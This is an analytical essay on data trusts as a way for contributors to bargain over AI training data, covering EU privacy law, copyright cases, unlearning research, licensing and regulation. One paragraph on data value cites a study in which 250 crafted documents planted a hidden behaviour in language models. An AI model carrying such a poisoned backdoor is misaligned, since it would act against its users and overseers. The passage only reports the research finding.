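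Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Several of them had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents and similar tools read for users. On 4 December, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that the companies had committed not to do this. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion on users and the people who write to them. Ruth's trustee could have objected for Ruth but not for her sister, who had never joined the trust.

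The EU may soon make it harder to withhold data. Under the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus, a new Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that many developers already do so, and that the article would settle a disputed point in their favour. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It adds that the Council's reference to the right to object gives people nothing new, since they already have that right.

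EAIF (2026), an industry body, defended the Commission's earlier version, arguing that developers would still have to weigh people's interests and respect objections. People could still object under either version, but a trustee would be less likely to persuade a regulator that a developer had no legitimate interest in the first place. The Parliament is not expected to settle its position until February 2027.

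White reports that the member states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. A narrower definition could have excluded some coded records from members' rights entirely. The legal scholar Douwe Korff welcomes the decision to drop the narrower definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue, according to *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), Lawgent's summary of his paper.

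### Copyright and fair use

Copyright gives people another ground for refusing, at least for things they have written, drawn or recorded. EU law always allows scientific researchers to copy works for text and data mining. Commercial developers may do so too, unless the rights holder opts out. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that opt-outs are hard to enforce because the industry has no common standard and developers rarely disclose their data. The rule also has no mechanism for rights holders who would agree to the copying in return for a fee.

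In the United States, developers rely on *fair use*, a defence that depends mainly on why someone copied a work and how the copying affects its market. Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost because they did not produce enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

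In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal cases to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled how the law applies to training generative AI.

For material on the open web, a trust can object and opt out on its members' behalf, but the developer may already have a copy, and opting out does not delete it. Common Crawl had gathered more than 300 billion pages by early 2026, according to *Rethinking AI data*.

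### How much a group's data matters

A large language model learns from so much text that no single writer makes a noticeable difference. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that one part of a model's prediction error shrinks roughly in proportion to D<sup>−0.28</sup>, where D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Removing a share *s* of the data therefore multiplies this part of the error by (1 − *s*)<sup>−0.28</sup>.

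Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If Ruth, a member of a data trust, had posted a million words, about as many as in ten novels, her posts would come to roughly 1.3 million tokens. Removing them from the training data would raise the part of the model's error that depends on the amount of data by about 0.000002%. If all 60,000 members of the trust had written as much and withdrew their posts together, the developer would lose 0.5% of its data and this part of the error would rise by 0.15%. Even losing half the data would raise it by only 21%.

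This calculation assumes that any text can substitute for any other, which is reasonable for restaurant reviews but not for data that teaches a model something it cannot learn elsewhere. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 specially written documents. A trustee could hardly threaten to poison the data, but the experiment shows that a small amount of unusual text can have a large effect.

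Suppose that 2,000 people in a country have a rare muscle disease, and 1,500 of them join a trust and wear sensors that record how they move at home. If the trust refused to share the recordings, a developer who wants to predict relapses would lose three-quarters of the possible data. These 1,500 people have far more bargaining power than 60,000 forum users, unless the developer can get the same data elsewhere, such as from a hospital.

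Organisations hold most of the valuable data. Constantin and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of digital content sits on private servers that scrapers cannot reach, including X-rays, engineering files and customer records. They expect developers to want more of it as AI takes on specialised work. The Irish case supports this, since companies would not have planned to train on private messages if they already had all the human writing they could use. But usually the organisation can sell the data, not the people in its records. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit negotiated the deal and kept the money, which came to less than a dollar a year for each of its 73 million daily users.

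### Synthetic data as a substitute

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which other models generate. Constantin and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models deteriorated when trained on the output of earlier models. This suggests that developers will keep needing data from people, which lends some support to the case for a trust. However, the deterioration was worst when generated text replaced human text, and developers usually mix the two.

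In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage, and textbook-style synthetic text alone did notably worse in many areas.

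Synthetic data therefore lets developers get more training data from existing human text. This weakens the bargaining position of a trust for forum users, because a developer can rewrite the posts it already has instead of paying for new ones. The 1,500 patients are in a better position, because rewriting old text cannot produce future measurements of their muscles. However, their existing recordings might be enough to generate realistic synthetic patients. The trustee should agree terms for this use before sharing any recordings, since the developer might never need more data from the trust.

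### After the model is trained

Withdrawing consent stops a developer from using someone's records in future, but it doesn't change a finished model. Training spreads the influence of each text across billions of numbers, mixed with the influence of every other text, so there is no separate file on each person for the developer to delete. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current methods.

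Courts have disagreed over whether a trained model still contains its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, which the court treated as copying.

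Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. The most reliable methods build in this ability from the start. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing the data into separate portions, training a small model on each and combining the models' answers. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used their data. This method is hard to apply to a large language model, which works well partly because it learns from all the data together.

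The cheaper methods adjust a finished model until it appears to have forgotten, and tests of them have been discouraging:

- Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on books and news articles. Most stopped the model from repeating the text, but all except one left severe traces that could reveal whether a text had been in the training data.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compressed models after unlearning, as companies often do to save memory. The models had kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and compression brought this up to 83%.
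- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. The models then recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on other forgotten facts.

Better deletion methods may exist by now, but in July 2026 the EDPB still described guaranteed deletion as a future possibility. Until deletion can be guaranteed, it expects developers to use filters that stop a model from revealing sensitive data. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), written by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, objects that a filter hides the data without removing it. A search engine can remove a result for one person on request, but a model developer has no equivalent. A trustee may also be unable to tell from outside whether a member's story has been removed from a model or only blocked from its output.

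### Keeping control by other means

A trustee can get some control over how developers use the trust's data by contract. The licence could forbid certain uses, expire after two years and require a developer that breaks the terms to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. A court would probably hesitate to make a developer delete a model that cost $1 billion over one trust's data, so deletion clauses are more credible for small, specialised models.

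Training inside an enclave keeps the dataset from leaking but does not limit what a developer does with the finished model after removing it. The trust could require the model to stay in the enclave too and let the developer's customers send it questions there. This would suit a hospital tool but would be hard to accept for a company that wants to run its model on phones.

One better option for members who may change their minds is to let a model look up their data without training on it. Constantin and colleagues describe *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to a user's question before the model answers. If the trust runs the collection of documents, it can delete a member's posts and the system will no longer retrieve them, although the trust cannot withdraw answers the system has already given.

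A data trust could also train a removable part of a model. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues describe a language model made of separate modules, which data owners can train on their own data without sharing it. Adding the modules improved a model trained on public data by 41% on average across 31 tasks, and an owner could later withdraw a module without anyone retraining the rest. A trust could own such a module and rent it out. If one member withdrew, the trust would still have to retrain its module, but that costs far less than retraining the whole model. The trust would need engineers, computers and developers willing to build their models this way.

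Trustees also keep some influence because developers often release new models. If a developer breaks the terms of a licence this year, the trust may refuse to supply data for next year's model. This works for data that goes out of date, such as current speech or disease records, but gives little power to someone who contributed only a novel written in 1998.

### Loyalty when members disagree about AI

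The strongest argument for a data trust is that its trustee owes the contributors a duty they can enforce. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes data trusts as one of several ways for communities to govern the resources behind AI instead of leaving them to companies or governments. Unlike most statements of AI ethics, a trust gives a trustee control over pooled data and binds her to the interests of the people it concerns. Garrido-Merchán cites an earlier argument that ethical principles alone cannot govern AI, partly because developers lack fiduciary duties like those of doctors. A data trust would create such a duty, but it would bind the trustee rather than the developer.

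This duty is most useful when members agree about what they want, so the sceptics' case is stronger when members disagree. Suppose a defence company offers Ruth's trust $5 million for recordings of members' voices. Some members would be glad to receive $83 each, some would approve because they think their country should have better defences, and others would be horrified.

The English pensions case *Cowan v Scargill* (1985) shows how a court might approach this. Trustees appointed by the miners' union wanted to stop their pension fund from investing overseas or in industries that competed with coal. The court ruled against them, holding that trustees must put their own politics aside and pursue the beneficiaries' best interests, which for a pension fund are normally financial. A data trust set up to earn its members money might therefore have to take the defence company's offer seriously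 unless its terms excluded military uses. Before anyone makes an offer, its founders should write down which kinds of AI they will not support.

The trustee could also set different terms for different groups of members. If a quarter of Ruth's trust opted out, roughly the share of choral singers who were wary of outsiders training on their recordings, the trustee would still have 45,000 members to negotiate for. But each further division leaves her with less to offer, and grouping members by the uses they allow works only if the model has a specific use. A general-purpose model that learns from patients' letters can help a doctor write to a patient or help an insurer reject a claim. The trustee can forbid one of these uses in the contract, but she would have to monitor all of the developer's customers to know whether they complied.

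Garrido-Merchán's own framework helps to show why non-members are a harder problem. He uses principles that the economist Elinor Ostrom drew from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had long run successfully. Two of them are that the community should have clear boundaries and that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. A fishing village can follow both, because the people who use the fishery are also most of the people affected by its rules. But a model trained on one group's medical records may be used to decide how quickly millions of other patients see a specialist, so a trust with a clear list of members will leave out most of the people it affects.

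Viljoen's objection is especially strong here because a trustee who negotiates well for her members may leave everyone else worse off. She might obtain free access to a diagnostic tool for her members and leave other patients to pay for it. A charitable trust would have to consider the wider public, but its contributors would usually lose the right to sue, on which Garrido-Merchán's argument for trusts relies. The founders can choose whom the trustee must serve, but they cannot give contributors and the public equally strong claims to her loyalty when their interests conflict.

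### Two policy papers

Delacroix has since applied her idea to the creative industries. In *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, a policy brief based on a London workshop, Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026) argue that copyright reform is necessary but not enough. An individual artist who wants to opt out has to find every place where her work appears, learn each company's procedure and pay to enforce her decision. The brief calls for governments to support collective bargaining, test data trusts or cooperatives in particular sectors, and clarify the law on whether people can negotiate together over data rights.

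The brief describes the weakness of individual opt-outs well, and its proposal for trials in particular sectors is more realistic than a trust for everyone. But a group's bargaining power depends on its ability to refuse, and Aplin and colleagues do not explain how illustrators would stop developers from using pictures they already have. They also warn that training on AI-generated content makes models worse, but the experiments with mixed data suggest this is only partly true.

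Constantin and colleagues wrote their report for VIADUCT, a French-led project on sharing data for AI, after 25 interviews and two workshops in 2025. They divide data under EU law into copyrighted works, personal data, trade secrets, public-sector data and open data, but one dataset can belong to several of these categories at once. A news archive, for example, contains copyrighted articles about identifiable people, so a trustee would need both the publisher's permission to use the articles and a legal basis under the GDPR to process the personal data in them.

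They conclude that no single approach is enough. They review scraper blocking, opt-outs, privacy technology, licences and *data attribution*, which tries to measure how much each piece of data contributed to a model so that the developer can pay for it. They consider attribution impractical at scale, so a trust would probably have to divide its income by a simple rule, such as an equal payment to each member. The VIADUCT report is more useful than the policy brief for someone designing a contract, but it focuses more on organisations that hold data than on the people the data is about, so a hospital could follow its advice and still leave patients without a trustee.

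### Collective licensing

Creators already have an alternative to a data trust in collecting societies, which have licensed music to broadcasters and concert halls for more than a century. These societies take over or manage the rights of thousands of songwriters, charge one fee and divide the money. Songwriters can legally transfer copyright, so the societies avoid the doubt about whether people can transfer their GDPR rights. EU law requires the societies to act in the best interests of the rights holders they represent.

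Some collecting societies are now dealing with AI. STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched a licence in September 2025 that lets AI companies train on participating members' songs for royalties. GEMA, its German counterpart, brought the Munich case about memorised lyrics, which few songwriters could have afforded to bring alone. Under *extended collective licensing*, which is common in the Nordic countries, a society that represents enough people in a field can also license the works of people who never joined, unless they opt out. This would largely avoid the problem of recruiting members.

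For published songs, books and photographs, a collecting society therefore looks like a better choice than a data trust, because it already has the rights, members and payment system. But it depends just as much on courts deciding that developers need permission. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* won about $3,000 per book because Anthropic had kept pirated copies, and the judge had allowed the training itself.

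Copyright also covers only part of what people might want to protect. Ruth has copyright in her forum posts but not in her heart rate or shopping data, and the forum's terms probably give the forum a broad licence to use the posts. A collecting society would have no reason to check whether a model trained on her posts reveals her illness.

### Direct regulation

Regulation, like Balkin's proposed rules, covers people who have not joined a trust. Ireland's Data Protection Commission kept private messages out of several companies' training data, both for users and for the people they wrote to, which no trust with 60,000 members could have done. The commission can also ask for changes before any training happens. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how companies voluntarily discuss products with it before launching them in Europe.

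A regulator can only enforce existing law, which the Omnibus may weaken. Regulators generally negotiate with companies without users present, and users cannot dismiss a regulator that settles for too little. Privacy World argues that the EDPB's draft would, in practice, mostly require developers to document that they had been careful. A trustee could ask for more than the legal minimum, such as a share of the profits or a ban on selling the model to insurers, if the trust's members had something the developer could not get elsewhere.

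A trust may be most useful for data that the law makes difficult to scrape. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from using data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Jameson's *Mind the gap* explains that none of these exceptions fits AI development neatly, and that scrapers cannot reliably tell in advance whether they will collect such data. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions. A trustee could ask the 1,500 patients with the muscle disease whether a named developer may train a particular model on their recordings, and give the developer a clear legal basis for using the data of those who agree. A collecting society could not do this, because copyright does not cover muscle spasms, and a regulator cannot consent for the patients.
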